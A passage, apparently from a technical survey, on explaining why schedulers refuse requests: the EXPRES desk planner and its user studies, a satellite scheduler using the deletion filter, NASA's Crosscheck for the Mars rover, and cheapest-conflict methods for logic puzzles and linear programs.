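In other cases the explanation could mislead. For example, a team might have two desks on a single day. Alice and Fei form one working group, Edith and George form another, and Edith and Fei each prefer to come in that day. Nobody has a meeting or a minimum. The planner can choose Alice and Fei or Edith and George, and either choice satisfies one pair's wish to meet and one preferred day. If it happens to choose Alice and Fei, and Edith complains, EXPRES explains both desks by the working group, which is more important than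 her preferred day. Each reason is well defined, but the planner could have given Edith a desk with an equally good result by its own measure.

When a reason cites a preference with the same rank as the refused one, Pozanco and colleagues take this to suggest a tie, meaning that another optimal schedule would have granted the request. In the two-desk example, Fei's preferred day would be such a reason, but the objective selects the working group instead because it has a better rank, so the tie is missed. Such a reason can also wrongly suggest a tie. In the original team, Fei's preferred day is a well-defined reason against Edith's Thursday, but the swap would make the schedule worse.

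Lera-Leri and colleagues raise roughly this objection. They credit EXPRES with giving reasons but don't regard its explanations as contrastive, although Pozanco and colleagues present them that way. EXPRES uses a foil, Edith at a desk on Thursday, to decide which assignments need a reason, but it never works out a schedule in which the foil is true. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method from the same laboratory that does work out such a schedule.

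Scheduling a whole company again for every complaint could be slow, whereas EXPRES only has to look up preferences in a schedule it already has. But the designer must write the INVOLVED and AFFECTED functions for each new kind of schedule and can easily leave something out, as with Edith's two-day limit.

### Simulated refusals

To test the speed, Pozanco and colleagues generated 100 random scheduling problems for each of three team sizes: 10, 30 and 50 employees. Half of a team could come in on any one day, as under the bank's actual policy. The best schedules for the teams of 50 satisfied about 148 preferences on average and left 280 unsatisfied. The researchers picked one unsatisfied preference of each of the four types from each problem, giving 1,200 questions to answer.

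The solver, CPLEX, found an optimal explanation in under half a second on average, even for 50 employees. This is fast enough for any office, but it is not much of a test of the MILP, because the problem splits into one easy choice per desk. Listing every explanation is harder because the choices multiply. A day with 25 desks and two possible reasons for each has more than 33 million explanations. For teams of 10, the program listed all the explanations, an average of 19.7 per question, in under a second. For the larger teams, it could not finish within its 30-second limit.

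Requests of low importance have the most explanations, because almost any other preference can count against them. In the teams of 10, a preferred day that was refused had 44.5 explanations on average. Two explanations of the same refusal differed on average in 2.3 of their five reasons, so a manager could often choose between quite different ones.

In the teams of 10, EXPRES could not explain about 35 per cent of refused minimum-day requests, which are the refusals the company considers most serious. Only other people's satisfied minimums can count as reasons for refusing one, and Pozanco and colleagues attribute the failures to teams so short of desks that the schedule satisfied few minimums. A refused minimum also needs a separate reason for every other person's place in the week, so a single colleague with a day to spare can leave a place without a reason. The model is then infeasible,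 and the employee gets no explanation, even for the desks that do have reasons.

### Ten schedulers and 28 employees

The first of two user studies examined how people explain a refusal. The researchers interviewed ten managers and assistants who had used the bank's scheduling tool and rated their familiarity with it at 4.9 out of 5. Each saw the preferences and schedule of Edith's whole team and typed an answer to her question. Each then did the same for Ivan, who had asked for a Wednesday and belonged to a fictitious team of 20 people with 12 desks. They took an average of 196 seconds for Edith and 186 for Ivan, while EXPRES took less than a second for each.

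None of the 20 answers was complete, sound or optimal by the definitions above, which is not surprising because nobody had asked for one reason per desk. Some were wrong. For example, one person wrote that Edith had not listed Thursday as a preferred day, although she had. But two answers about Ivan contained the main point of an EXPRES explanation in a single sentence. One was that "preferred days is the last condition that is satisfied", and in the other, the person also wrote that his request had the lowest priority.

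In the second study, 28 employees whose schedules had come from the tool took the part of Edith and then Ivan. For each question, they read six answers in random order, three from EXPRES and three from the first study, and ranked the three that satisfied them most. In the table, an answer gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Answer | Edith: total of ranks | Picked by | Points | Ivan: total of ranks | Picked by | Points |
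|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPRES, optimal | 8 | 22 | 47 | 28 | 23 | 55 |
| EXPRES, mostly or only working groups | 13 | 19 | 36 | 36 | 17 | 28 |
| EXPRES, with one preferred day | 12 | 14 | 24 | 31 | 11 | 17 |
| Human, many people wanted the day | – | 17 | 37 | – | 14 | 34 |
| Human, second answer | – | 5 | 10 | – | 8 | 12 |
| Human, third answer | – | 7 | 14 | – | 11 | 22 |

Participants clearly favoured the optimal explanation. 78.6 per cent picked it for Edith and 82.1 per cent for Ivan, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Together, the EXPRES answers received 55 of the 84 choices for Edith and 51 of 84 for Ivan, a statistically significant lead over the human answers.

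Pozanco and colleagues conclude that people like explanations that are sound, complete and consistent with the company's priorities. The results best support the claim about priorities, since all three EXPRES answers were sound and complete by the researchers' definitions, but people liked some much more than others. The total of ranks predicted which answer people would pick most often, but not which would come second. In both scenarios, fewer people picked the answer with one preferred day than the one about working groups, even though its total was lower. This may be because the template introduced all the reasons as "more important preferences", including a colleague's preferred day, and participants could see from the list of priorities that this was no more important than their own.

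The vaguest answer also did well, which is harder to explain if people prefer complete explanations. For Edith, this answer was only that "too many of the team members" had asked for Thursday. In both scenarios, it beat the EXPRES answer with a preferred day and came second overall on points, ahead of two of the three EXPRES answers. Pozanco and colleagues take this to mean that a brief, simple explanation is enough for a general user.

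The answer about Edith is also true. Bob and Alice had meetings on Thursday, and Edith, Han, Daphne and Fei preferred that day, so there were six requests for five desks. But the answer doesn't explain who got the desks, since two went to George and Charlie, who hadn't asked for Thursday. Participants saw only their own preferences and their own week, so they couldn't know any of this. Nor could they check whether three colleagues really had to come in to meet their minimums, or whether a swap would have worked. The study therefore measured how satisfying people find an explanation they cannot check. This is worth knowing because most employees who receive a refusal are in that position, but a false explanation in the same format might have satisfied participants just as well.

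The human answers used for comparison were also weak in some respects. They were unedited chat messages, and one referred to "the 1th". Three researchers shortlisted the answers they thought best but left out both of the short, accurate ones about Ivan's low priority. Including a tidy one-sentence version of those two would have tested whether readers want a reason for each desk or just the rule that decided the outcome.

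One of the messy answers correctly gave part of the reason why the swap fails, which EXPRES had missed. Its writer noted that Edith had a maximum of two days and "it maxed out the days she can come in". Participants could have confirmed this from the schedule on their screens, but only five of the 28 picked that answer, perhaps because its first half wrongly suggested that she had not asked for the day properly.

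Every group in the study received explanations, and Pozanco and colleagues leave open whether explanations make people happier with their schedules. Another option is to test what people can do with an explanation. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) reports a study that measured how quickly and accurately 28 employees of a company called Terranova repaired faulty schedules with and without an explanation tool.

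### Other people's private reasons

When a decision depends on someone else's preference, explaining it discloses something about that person. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) give the example of two teachers who share a classroom. Bob would like to finish by three o'clock but has to teach until four because Alice can't teach after two. The researchers ask whether the system should tell Bob this, and whether it matters if the two are friends or have never met. The law may also limit what an explanation can include. In *Privacy-Aware Explanations for Team Formation*, Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra (2022) note that under data-protection law, an explanation must not disclose private data.

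EXPRES deals with this mainly by removing names after it has chosen the reasons, which protects less than it appears to. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) separates four things that people may want to hide: who is taking part, whether a constraint exists, what it contains, and what the decision was. Removing names hides at most the first, and in a team of eight it may not hide even that. Suppose Edith can see who comes in on which days. She would notice that Bob, George and Charlie are in whenever they aren't away, and could guess that they are the three with minimum days. That leaves Alice and Fei, so she would know that one of them has an important meeting on Thursday. *MNC* (2026), a paper on private communication between AI agents, makes the same point about meeting schedules, where deleting a word like "medical" is not enough if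 the remaining pattern reveals the reason.

Leaving out names protects people better in a larger group. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) describes an auction in which the system tells everyone when the first bid has come in, but not who made it. A losing bidder can then work out why she lost without learning whether a particular rival had bid. With only two bidders, the announcement would reveal that the rival had bid. A message about 12 desks in a team of 20 falls somewhere between a two-bidder auction and a large one.

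Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh (2023), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, criticise EXPRES for treating privacy as an afterthought. Their own system chooses the reasons by looking for the explanation with the smallest privacy loss. Each employee has access to only some of the constraints, and the privacy loss of an explanation is the number of constraints in it that its reader has no right to see. To form an explanation, the system removes the negated query from a minimal conflict. The remaining constraints prove the query, which EXPRES's reasons do not.

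In their example, Thanos wants only morning or afternoon shifts and gets neither on Tuesday. One explanation is that Rose has the morning shift and two people can't have the same shift. The other is that Vicky has the afternoon shift. Thanos may see Rose's constraints but not Vicky's, so the first explanation has a privacy loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1. The system therefore gives him the first.

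However, the explanation about Rose accounts only for the morning. Vasileiou and colleagues can treat it as sufficient because they ask the system to explain why Thanos lacks at least one of the morning and afternoon shifts, but he wants to know why he has neither. Answering his question requires both Rose and Vicky, so the privacy loss is 1 and there is no alternative explanation to choose. Their algorithm can also choose a conflict with more privacy loss than necessary, because it gives large weights to the constraints a reader may see and looks for the conflict with the largest total weight. It would choose a conflict with ten public constraints and three private ones over a conflict with two public constraints and no private ones. Putting the weights on the private constraints and looking for the conflict with the smallest total weight would match their definition better.

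They also asked 60 people, recruited online, to imagine that a scheduler had ignored their shift preferences. Participants chose between an explanation that named a colleague and revealed the colleague's private constraint, and one that cited only a public rule. Of the participants, 83.4 per cent chose the public rule. Of those, 54 per cent were satisfied with it, 22 per cent were indifferent and 24 per cent were unsatisfied, so fewer than half of all participants both chose it and found it satisfying. The study doesn't settle the dispute with EXPRES, because nobody saw a colleague's reason with the name removed.

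The lukewarm satisfaction may be partly due to what a public rule leaves out. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that if Thanos may not see his colleagues' constraints, the explanation should omit Rose's and tell him only that no two employees can have the same shift. That rule would also hold if Thanos had the morning shift and Rose had the evening. It doesn't distinguish the schedule he got from the one he wanted, so by Lipton's test it can't explain why somebody else got the morning shift.

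## A satellite scheduler: removing constraints until only a minimal conflict is left

Khan, of the Canadian company Serana AI, explains the schedules of Earth-observation satellites by working out what would have happened if the planner had granted a rejected request. EXPRES, the program for office desks, gives reasons for a refusal without doing this. Khan's program forces the rejected order into the schedule and runs the solver again. If no schedule can include the order, the program removes constraints one at a time until only a minimal conflict is left. This procedure works for MILPs in general.

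### Pictures, storage and downlinks

An order is a customer's request for a picture of some place. A satellite can take the picture only during an imaging pass, when it flies over the place, and can send it to the ground only during a downlink pass, when it is in contact with a ground station. In between, the picture takes up storage on board. The scheduler makes yes-or-no decisions about orders, imaging passes and downlink passes, and these are its main constraints:

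| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| for each order: the sum of its assignments to passes ≤ 1 | a satellite photographs each order at most once |
| imaging pass ≤ the sum of later downlink passes on the same satellite | a picture needs a downlink afterwards |
| pass i + pass j ≤ 1 | a satellite can't use two passes that overlap or leave it too little time to turn |
| 0 ≤ initial storage + all changes so far ≤ capacity | the storage never overflows or falls below empty |

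The objective adds up the values of the scheduled orders, with more weight for higher priorities, and subtracts penalties for forecast cloud, late delivery and each downlink pass. No order is compulsory, so the solver can drop any of them to make room for something better.

A conflict straight from the solver would be a list of numbered inequalities, so Khan gives every constraint a tag, such as "storage", "downlink", "temporal" or "policy". The program can use these tags to write a message in an operator's terms. Tags also shorten the message. For example, the program can report storage limits at several consecutive passes as a single storage problem. Other software may rephrase the message but must not add claims to it.

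A correct conflict can still be explained incorrectly, and Khan's own sample message seems to be an example. According to the message, order *a* needs a certain imaging pass, that pass clashes with another one serving order *b*, and no other pass for *a* has a usable downlink. But order *b* is optional, so the clash doesn't make *a* impossible. At most, the solver would have to drop *b* to give *a* the pass.

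Before the solver starts, the program leaves out assignments that can't work, such as passes after an order's deadline or under too much forecast cloud, to keep the model small. The reasons for leaving them out therefore can't appear in a conflict found by the solver. Suppose an order has one clear pass, for which there is no storage, and one cloudy pass that the program has left out. Storage would be the only reason in the conflict, although the operator might prefer to accept the cloud.

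### Orders that are possible but outbid

Some rejected orders could be scheduled, but only in place of better ones. For each of these, the program lists the orders it would displace and how much the objective would drop. The drop is useful for comparing orders, but an operator can't read it as money because it combines customer value with penalties for cloud, delay and downlinks.

Khan also tries to remove unnecessary entries from the list of displaced orders. The program takes a displaced order off the list if some schedule could include both it and the rejected order. This test can remove orders that should stay. In the workshop with optional jobs, the best timetable has B and C, and forcing A in displaces B. But A and B fit together if C is left out instead, so the program would take B off the list and report that A displaces nothing and lowers the score by 2 points. The program should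 keep the rest of the new timetable, A and C, in place during the test. B would then stay on the list, because A, B and C don't all fit.

### The deletion filter

The procedure for finding a minimal conflict is called the deletion filter. According to Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, Dravnieks introduced it in 1989 for linear programs, and researchers in constraint programming rediscovered it in 1993. It starts from an infeasible set of constraints and goes through them once:

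1. Remove a constraint and ask the solver whether a plan can meet the others.
2. If no plan can, leave the constraint out for good.
3. If a plan can, put the constraint back.
4. Go on to the next constraint.

The solver doesn't need an objective, because each test has a yes-or-no answer. A model with 110 constraints takes at most 110 tests.

The result is a minimal conflict because it is infeasible and removing any member makes it feasible. It is infeasible because the set was infeasible at the start, and the filter leaves a constraint out only when the others remain infeasible without it. The filter put each member *c* back because, when it tested *c*, a plan could meet all the other constraints still in the set. The final result without *c* is a subset of those constraints, so the same plan meets it too.

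The second part relies on the fact that removing a constraint from a MILP never rules out a plan. It would fail for answer set programs, where removing a rule can rule one out.

In the workshop, the negotiable constraints are B, C and the closing rule. The filter needs three tests, and the result depends on the order of the tests.

| Order of tests | Constraint removed | Left alongside job A | Can a plan meet them? | What the filter does |
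|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing rule last | B | C, closing rule | no | leaves B out |
| | C | closing rule | no | leaves C out |
| | closing rule | none | yes | puts the closing rule back |
| closing rule first | closing rule | B, C | no | leaves the closing rule out |
| | B | C | yes | puts B back |
| | C | B | yes | puts C back |

The first run returns {closing rule} and the second returns {B, C}. Chinneck's general rule is that the filter returns the conflict whose first-tested member comes latest in the list of tests. As long as another conflict remains, the filter can permanently remove the first member it tests from a conflict, which eliminates that conflict. In the workshop, {B, C} survives only in the two of six possible orders where the filter tests the closing rule before both jobs.

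A designer can use this to steer the explanation by putting constraints that users would find obscure early in the list, where the filter is more likely to discard them. Chinneck describes software that offers more direct control, with codes that tell it to remove a constraint at once, to favour or avoid removing it, or never to remove it. These codes can help when a model contains several versions of the same conflict and some are easier to understand than others.

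Khan calls the result "the smallest set of rules" that together make the order impossible. This is wrong, because the second run returned two members when one was enough. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis*, a 1997 paper by Chinneck that Khan cites, treats having few constraints as a further property that makes diagnosis easier, and looks for ways to achieve it.

One way is the elastic filter, which lets the solver stretch constraints instead of removing them. The solver finds the plan with the least total stretching. The program then makes the stretched constraints rigid and repeats until no plan exists. In the workshop, the solver might let A run an hour past closing and cut B from three hours to one. With the closing rule and B rigid, no plan can include A, so these two constraints contain a conflict, and the deletion filter reduces them to {closing rule}. But the solver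 could equally well have cut an hour from each of B and C. The closing rule, B and C would then all be rigid, and the deletion filter could again return {B, C}. The elastic filter is good at finding small conflicts but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

### Ten orders and one ground station

Khan tested the method on a 12-hour schedule for three radar satellites, using real orbital data. The only ground station, on Svalbard in the Arctic, was too far north for two of the satellites to contact. The third, in a near-polar orbit, had four downlink passes. Each satellite had 8 gigabytes of storage, with 1.6 free at the start, and each of the ten orders needed 1.8. The scheduler accepted one order. It could have accepted two others but selected something more valuable, and the remaining seven were impossible.

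The seven conflicts contained 15 constraints in total, an average of 2.1 each, and none had more than three. Khan assessed them in four ways:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| soundness | the cited constraints are in the model and infeasible together, and each one is necessary | 15 of 15 constraints passed |
| minimality | no smaller part of the conflict is infeasible | all 7 conflicts passed |
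| stability | the conflicts stay the same when the solver's random seed changes | identical for 8 seeds |
| repair | the order becomes possible after a change to the kinds of constraint cited | 7 of 7 orders |

Soundness is a much stronger property here than in EXPRES. But as Khan notes, the algorithm guarantees soundness and stability by construction. It also guarantees minimality by construction. Perfect scores therefore show that the program has no obvious bugs, but they don't show whether its explanations are useful.

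The stability test is also limited because it varied the random seed but not the sequence of the constraints. The seed can change how the solver searches but not the correct answer to whether a plan exists, so the filter makes the same choices each time. Changing the sequence can change the conflict completely, as it does in the workshop, so an operator could get a different explanation after someone rearranges the model. The test also covered only impossible orders. When an order is possible but loses to more valuable ones, and the solver could displace either of two equally valuable orders, the seed may well determine which one the operator is told about.

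The repairs are better evidence, because the algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will work. In the workshop, {closing rule} would pass every other test but fail the repair test. All seven repairs worked, so no order in the satellite schedule had a second, unrelated obstacle after the first repair. But this result covers only one schedule, and Chinneck presents the usual procedure as a cycle of finding a conflict, repairing it and checking whether another remains.

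### Explanations from outside the solver

For comparison, Khan wrote a program that explains refusals by inspecting the finished schedule. For each imaging pass that could serve the order, it lists the reasons the pass is blocked, then reports the shortest list. According to Khan, existing systems for explaining satellite schedules also work from outside the solver, whether they present the results as arguments, knowledge graphs or generated text.

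The comparison program missed part of the cause for all three orders with a joint cause. For ORD-01, the two satellites that never reach Svalbard could take the picture but not send it down. The near-polar satellite could send it down but was 0.2 gigabytes short of storage. The minimal conflict correctly includes both obstacles, because removing either would allow the order. The comparison program chose a pass on one of the first two satellites and reported only the missing downlink.

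Khan considers this the more serious kind of error and warns that incomplete reasons lead to corrections that have no effect. In this case, however, an operator who arranged a suitable ground station for the first two satellites would get the picture. The harm is that the operator wouldn't hear about the other option, freeing 0.2 gigabytes on the third satellite, which may be much easier. A slightly better program would have listed the obstacle for each satellite and so revealed both options, although it still couldn't prove that those obstacles were the whole explanation.

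The second kind of error was listing an unneeded cause, which the program did for two of the seven orders. It listed both storage and a missing downlink, while the minimal conflict contained only storage. An operator might then pay for a ground-station contact that doesn't help.

But a cause that is missing from one minimal conflict may still be needed, because it may belong to another. Suppose the filter attributes the refusal of job A to the closing rule, and a second program attributes it to jobs B and C leaving too few hours. Khan's scoring method treats the filter's output as the correct answer, so it would count B and C as unneeded causes. Yet the second explanation also proves that A can't be scheduled, and the workshop can't run A without resolving that conflict too.

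It isn't clear whether this happened with the two satellite orders. Khan writes that the satellites had no downlink, which would have blocked the orders however much storage there was. But both orders became possible after a repair aimed only at storage, so at least one pass must have had a downlink available.

Khan designed the schedule so that different constraints would block different satellites, and also wrote the program that did badly on it, so the error rates of 29 per cent and 100 per cent are best read as examples of what can go wrong. No shared test yet measures the faithfulness of reported reasons. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a large collection of satellite-scheduling problems, leaves this to future releases.

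Two studies of language models give more data on explanations written without a solver. In *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, Powell and Riccardi (2025) asked models about finished schedules for job shops, where each job passes through several machines. GPT-4's explanations were accurate 59 per cent of the time and LLaMA's 35 per cent.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *TRACE-cs*, gave GPT-4.1 a student's course schedule and all the constraints behind it, then asked 550 questions, such as why the schedule included one course instead of another. They judged 54.1 per cent of its explanations correct overall, with 62 per cent correct for questions about one course and 46.5 per cent for questions about six. GPT-4.1 often listed most or all of the constraints that applied, although it was told to give a minimal set. Their own system found a minimal conflict with a logic solver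 and used GPT-4.1 only to interpret the question and word the answer. They judged all of its explanations correct, and these were about half as long, but they took 14.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4.1 alone.

Newer models have long overtaken all three, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do. Vasileiou and Yeoh expected better reasoning models to narrow the gap. A program can check an explanation from any source if it names specific constraints. For a supposed conflict with three members, this takes four runs of the solver. One confirms that no plan meets all three constraints, and the others confirm, for each member, that a plan can meet the other two. Checking is also quicker than searching. In Khan's test, verifying all seven conflicts took 64 milliseconds, while finding them took 440.

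### The cost of a conflict

Computing a single explanation takes much longer than computing the schedule, because the filter runs the solver again for each constraint. Khan measured this on generated problems with ten satellites and five ground stations. One explanation took 176 milliseconds with 25 orders and 11.3 seconds with 200. Eight times as many orders thus took 64 times as long, roughly as expected if the number of tests and the time per test both grew in proportion to the number of orders. Explaining every impossible order in the batch of 200 took 14 minutes, although a company with enough computers could run the explanations in parallel.

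With 50 orders, going from 5 satellites to 30 raised the time per explanation from about half a second to 4.1 seconds. But the larger fleet could take more pictures, so the number of impossible orders fell from 30 to 7, and the total explanation time stayed under 30 seconds.

These times are acceptable for an operator who asks about a few orders, but harder models may take longer. Chinneck warns that the deletion filter is very slow for MILPs, because each test can require a full search and some searches may never finish. The usual remedy is to set a time limit, keep any constraint whose test runs out of time, and mark it as "dubious". The remaining set is still infeasible but may not be minimal, so the explanation could include a reason unrelated to the refusal.

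The filter can save tests by removing constraints in groups, but if removing a group makes a plan possible, it must go back and test that group's constraints one at a time. Another approach is to start with no constraints, add them until the set becomes infeasible, and then apply the filter only to that set. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* describes a built-in tool that includes both the adding and the deleting method, as well as a faster setting that does not guarantee a minimal set.

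Khan did not test the explanations on operators, and acknowledges that only user studies can show whether they help in practice.

### Crosscheck and the Mars rover

NASA has put a related tool, Crosscheck, into service for the Perseverance rover. The people who plan the rover's activities use a scheduler called Copilot, which places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards. Like the workshop's clerk, it can leave out an activity that would have fitted if another had been placed elsewhere. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck explains these omissions. Copilot works this way because it has to match the scheduler on the rover, whose computer is too slow to revise earlier placements. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives the same reason for the design of the onboard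 planner now in use.

Crosscheck first finds the earliest step at which the refused activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler with only the more important half of the activities ahead of the refused one. If the refused activity now fits, the other half contains the cause, and Crosscheck keeps halving until it finds the step. It then works out the times that each type of constraint allows. If no type rules out every time by itself, Crosscheck looks for pairs with no time in common, then for larger groups. Because it searches in order of size, it finds the smallest conflicts among these constraints, which the deletion filter might miss. The number of groups can double with each added constraint, but the largest conflict Agrawal and colleagues had seen in a realistic plan had three members.

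The conflict shows only that the activity doesn't fit around the activities already scheduled. This is weaker than Khan's proof, which covers every possible schedule, but it suits a scheduler that never moves an activity once it is placed. In one example, the activity had to wait for another to finish, and by then its permitted start times had passed. The planners could extend those times or change the constraints on the earlier activity so that it ran sooner.

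Some refusals don't reduce to a short conflict. If the battery would run too low, the cause is usually the combined energy use of many activities, so Crosscheck lets planners sort them by how much they use.

During development, planners tried the tool in weekly sessions. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases planners could tell what to change just from the note attached to the failed activity. They had more trouble with terms such as "valid intervals", and needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority to understand everything on the screen. The researchers give no figures for how often planners chose the right change. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool as part of the system for daily operations a few months after the landing, and *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell,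 Reich and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the mission's tools.

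## Logic puzzles: finding the cheapest set of reasons with an integer program

Crosscheck's search is practical only when conflicts are short. The deletion filter can handle longer ones but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest. Researchers in Belgium who were explaining logic puzzles used an integer program to find the easiest conflict in each case and prove that no easier one existed.

### The pasta puzzle

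In a logic-grid puzzle, the player uses clues to match people with things. The main example in Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, is about four people who ordered different pastas with different sauces at different prices. One clue is that the person who chose arrabiata sauce is either Angie or Elisa. Two general rules also apply, as in every such puzzle. Each person has exactly one sauce, one pasta and one price, and the matches must agree with each other. For example, if Angie chose arrabiata and the arrabiata came with farfalle, Angie ate farfalle.

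The program explains the solution step by step. Each step combines a few clues, rules and earlier facts to derive at least one new fact. The pasta puzzle takes 83 steps, none of which uses more than one clue.

Finding a step is the same problem as explaining a refusal. To explain why farfalle doesn't cost $8, the program assumes that it does, as if a user had requested it, and looks for a minimal conflict. The explanation is everything in the conflict except the assumption. Here it consists of some general rules, the clue that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon, and the facts that Damon didn't eat farfalle, that capellini doesn't cost $16, and that tagliolini doesn't cost $16.

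Few people would see at once why this rules out farfalle at $8, so Bogaerts and colleagues added a "nested" explanation that reaches the contradiction in easier steps. If farfalle cost $8, Damon could not have paid $8, because he ate something else. Farfalle also could not cost $16, so the $16 pasta would have to be rotini. But the clue would then require Damon to have paid $8.

Steps like these would help in the workshop too. The conflict {B, C} shows which commitments block job A but not how. Since A has the machine from 14:00, B and C must both start between 10:00 and 11:00. Whichever starts first will still be running when the other has to start.

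### Setting the weights

A player can often derive the same fact in several ways, some much easier than others. Bogaerts and colleagues set weights by hand, based on what they noticed while working on puzzles. Facts already in the grid are the easiest to use. General rules are also easy because they take the same form every time, and clues are harder. Their cost function adds 1 point for each fact, 5 for each clue or rule, and another 100 for each clue. A step that combines several general rules without a clue also adds 100. Gamba and colleagues simplified this to 1 for a fact, 60 for a general rule and 100 for a clue.

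With these weights, a longer explanation can have a lower total than a shorter one. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. One uses four filled cells and three rules, and the other uses eight filled cells and one rule. The first is smaller, with seven members instead of nine, but they consider the second easier to understand. At 60 points per rule and 1 per cell, the first totals 184 and the second 68.

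Good weights are of little use if the program can't find the lowest-weight explanation. Bogaerts and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes cited three negative facts when one positive fact would have been enough. They thought this might be because it looked for minimal conflicts, which don't necessarily have the lowest weight.

### Choosing a set and checking it

Gamba and colleagues solved this problem by extending a method that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2015 for finding smallest conflicts. The method alternates between a "master" integer program, which chooses a set of reasons, and an ordinary solver, which checks whether the set is a conflict.

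The master program has a variable h_c for each constraint c that an explanation may cite. The variable is 1 if the set includes the constraint and 0 if not, and w_c is the constraint's weight:

minimise the sum of w_c h_c, subject to: for every correction K found so far, the sum of h_c over the members of K ≥ 1

Here a correction is any set of constraints whose removal makes the request possible, whether or not it is minimal. The condition on K means that the chosen set must hit each correction, as every conflict does. There may be far too many corrections to list in advance, so the method starts with none and finds them as it goes:

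1. Solve the master program to get the cheapest set that hits every correction found so far.
2. Ask the solver whether a plan can meet the request and all the constraints in this set.
3. If no plan can, stop and return the set.
4. If a plan can, grow the set by adding other constraints for as long as a plan still exists.
5. Add the constraints left out to the master program as a new correction, and go back to step 1.

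In the workshop, job A is the enforced request, and the possible reasons are B, C and the closing rule. With weights of 1, 1 and 5, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Cheapest set that hits the corrections so far | Cost | Can a plan include it and job A? | Set after growing | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | 0 | yes | {B} | {C, closing rule} |
| 2 | {C} | 1 | yes | {C} | {B, closing rule} |
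| 3 | {B, C} | 2 | no | | |

By the third round, the master program must include C or the closing rule, and B or the closing rule. The closing rule alone meets both conditions but has a cost of 5, so the program selects B and C, which have a total cost of 2.

If all three weights are 1, C and the closing rule tie in the second round, but the answer is {closing rule} whichever one the master program picks. If it picks the closing rule, the solver finds no plan and the method stops. If it picks C, it then picks the closing rule in the third round, because that rule has weight 1 and the two jobs together have weight 2.

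The method would also work without growing the sets, but it would need more rounds. In the workshop with the original weights, it would take four rounds instead of three. In a small example from Gamba and colleagues, growing the sets reduces the number of rounds from 12 to 6.

Designers can add other conditions to the master program. For the puzzles, Gamba and colleagues use it to choose which fact to explain as well as the reasons for it. For each unexplained fact, they add the assumption that it is false to the possible members of the set, and they require the set to contain exactly one of these assumptions. The result is the easiest next step in the puzzle. A workshop could instead limit explanations to one reason. With weights of 1, 1 and 5, the answer would then be the closing rule, which has a weight of 5.

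### Why the result is the cheapest conflict

Suppose the method stops with a set S, and let T be any other set that conflicts with the request. T must include a member of every correction in the master program, because otherwise the correction would leave all of T, and so the conflict, in place. T is therefore a feasible solution to the master program. S is an optimal solution, so it costs no more than T.

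This proof doesn't require a complete list of corrections, so the method can stop early. If all the weights are positive, S is also minimal, because removing an unnecessary member would leave a conflict with a lower total weight.

The method always stops. Each new correction contains only constraints outside the grown set, so the set that the master program just chose doesn't hit it. The program therefore can't choose that set again, and there are only finitely many sets.

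The cost in each round is also a lower bound on the cost of every conflict. After the second round in the workshop, for example, we know that no explanation costs less than 1. If time runs out, a program can use the deletion filter to find some conflict and compare its cost with the bound.

Finding the cheapest conflict is probably harder than solving an ordinary MILP. With an NP problem, a computer can quickly check a correct guess. Here the guess is a set of reasons, and checking it means showing that no plan satisfies them all, which can be very hard. Gamba and colleagues show that for logical formulas like those of the puzzles, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. MILPs can express the same formulas, so their cheapest conflicts are at least as hard to find.

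### Linear programs: conflicts as corner points

If no variable has to be a whole number, checking a set of reasons is easy, and a single integer program can find the smallest conflict. This relies on the Farkas lemma, which says that a set of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with yA = 0 and yb < 0. If we multiply each inequality by its number in y and add the results, the variables cancel and we get 0 ≤ yb, which is a contradiction because yb is negative. Scaling all the multipliers by the same positive number preserves the contradiction, so we can choose them so that yb = −1.

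*Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities* (Gleeson and Ryan, 1990) reduced the search for all minimal conflicts to finding the vertices, or corner points, of a related polyhedron. *Some Structural and Algorithmic Properties of the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 1999) gives this polyhedron in a form equivalent to {y ≥ 0, yA = 0, yb = −1}. Each vertex corresponds to one minimal conflict, which consists of the inequalities whose multipliers in y are not zero.

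In the workshop, let a, b and c be the hours the machine spends on each job, and let e be the time A ends.

| Inequality | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −a ≤ −4 | job A needs at least four hours | s |
| −b ≤ −3 | job B needs at least three hours | s |
| −c ≤ −3 | job C needs at least three hours | s |
| a + b + c ≤ 8 | the machine is open for eight hours | s |
| −e ≤ −18 | job A ends no earlier than 18:00 | t |
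| e ≤ 17 | the machine closes at 17:00 | t |

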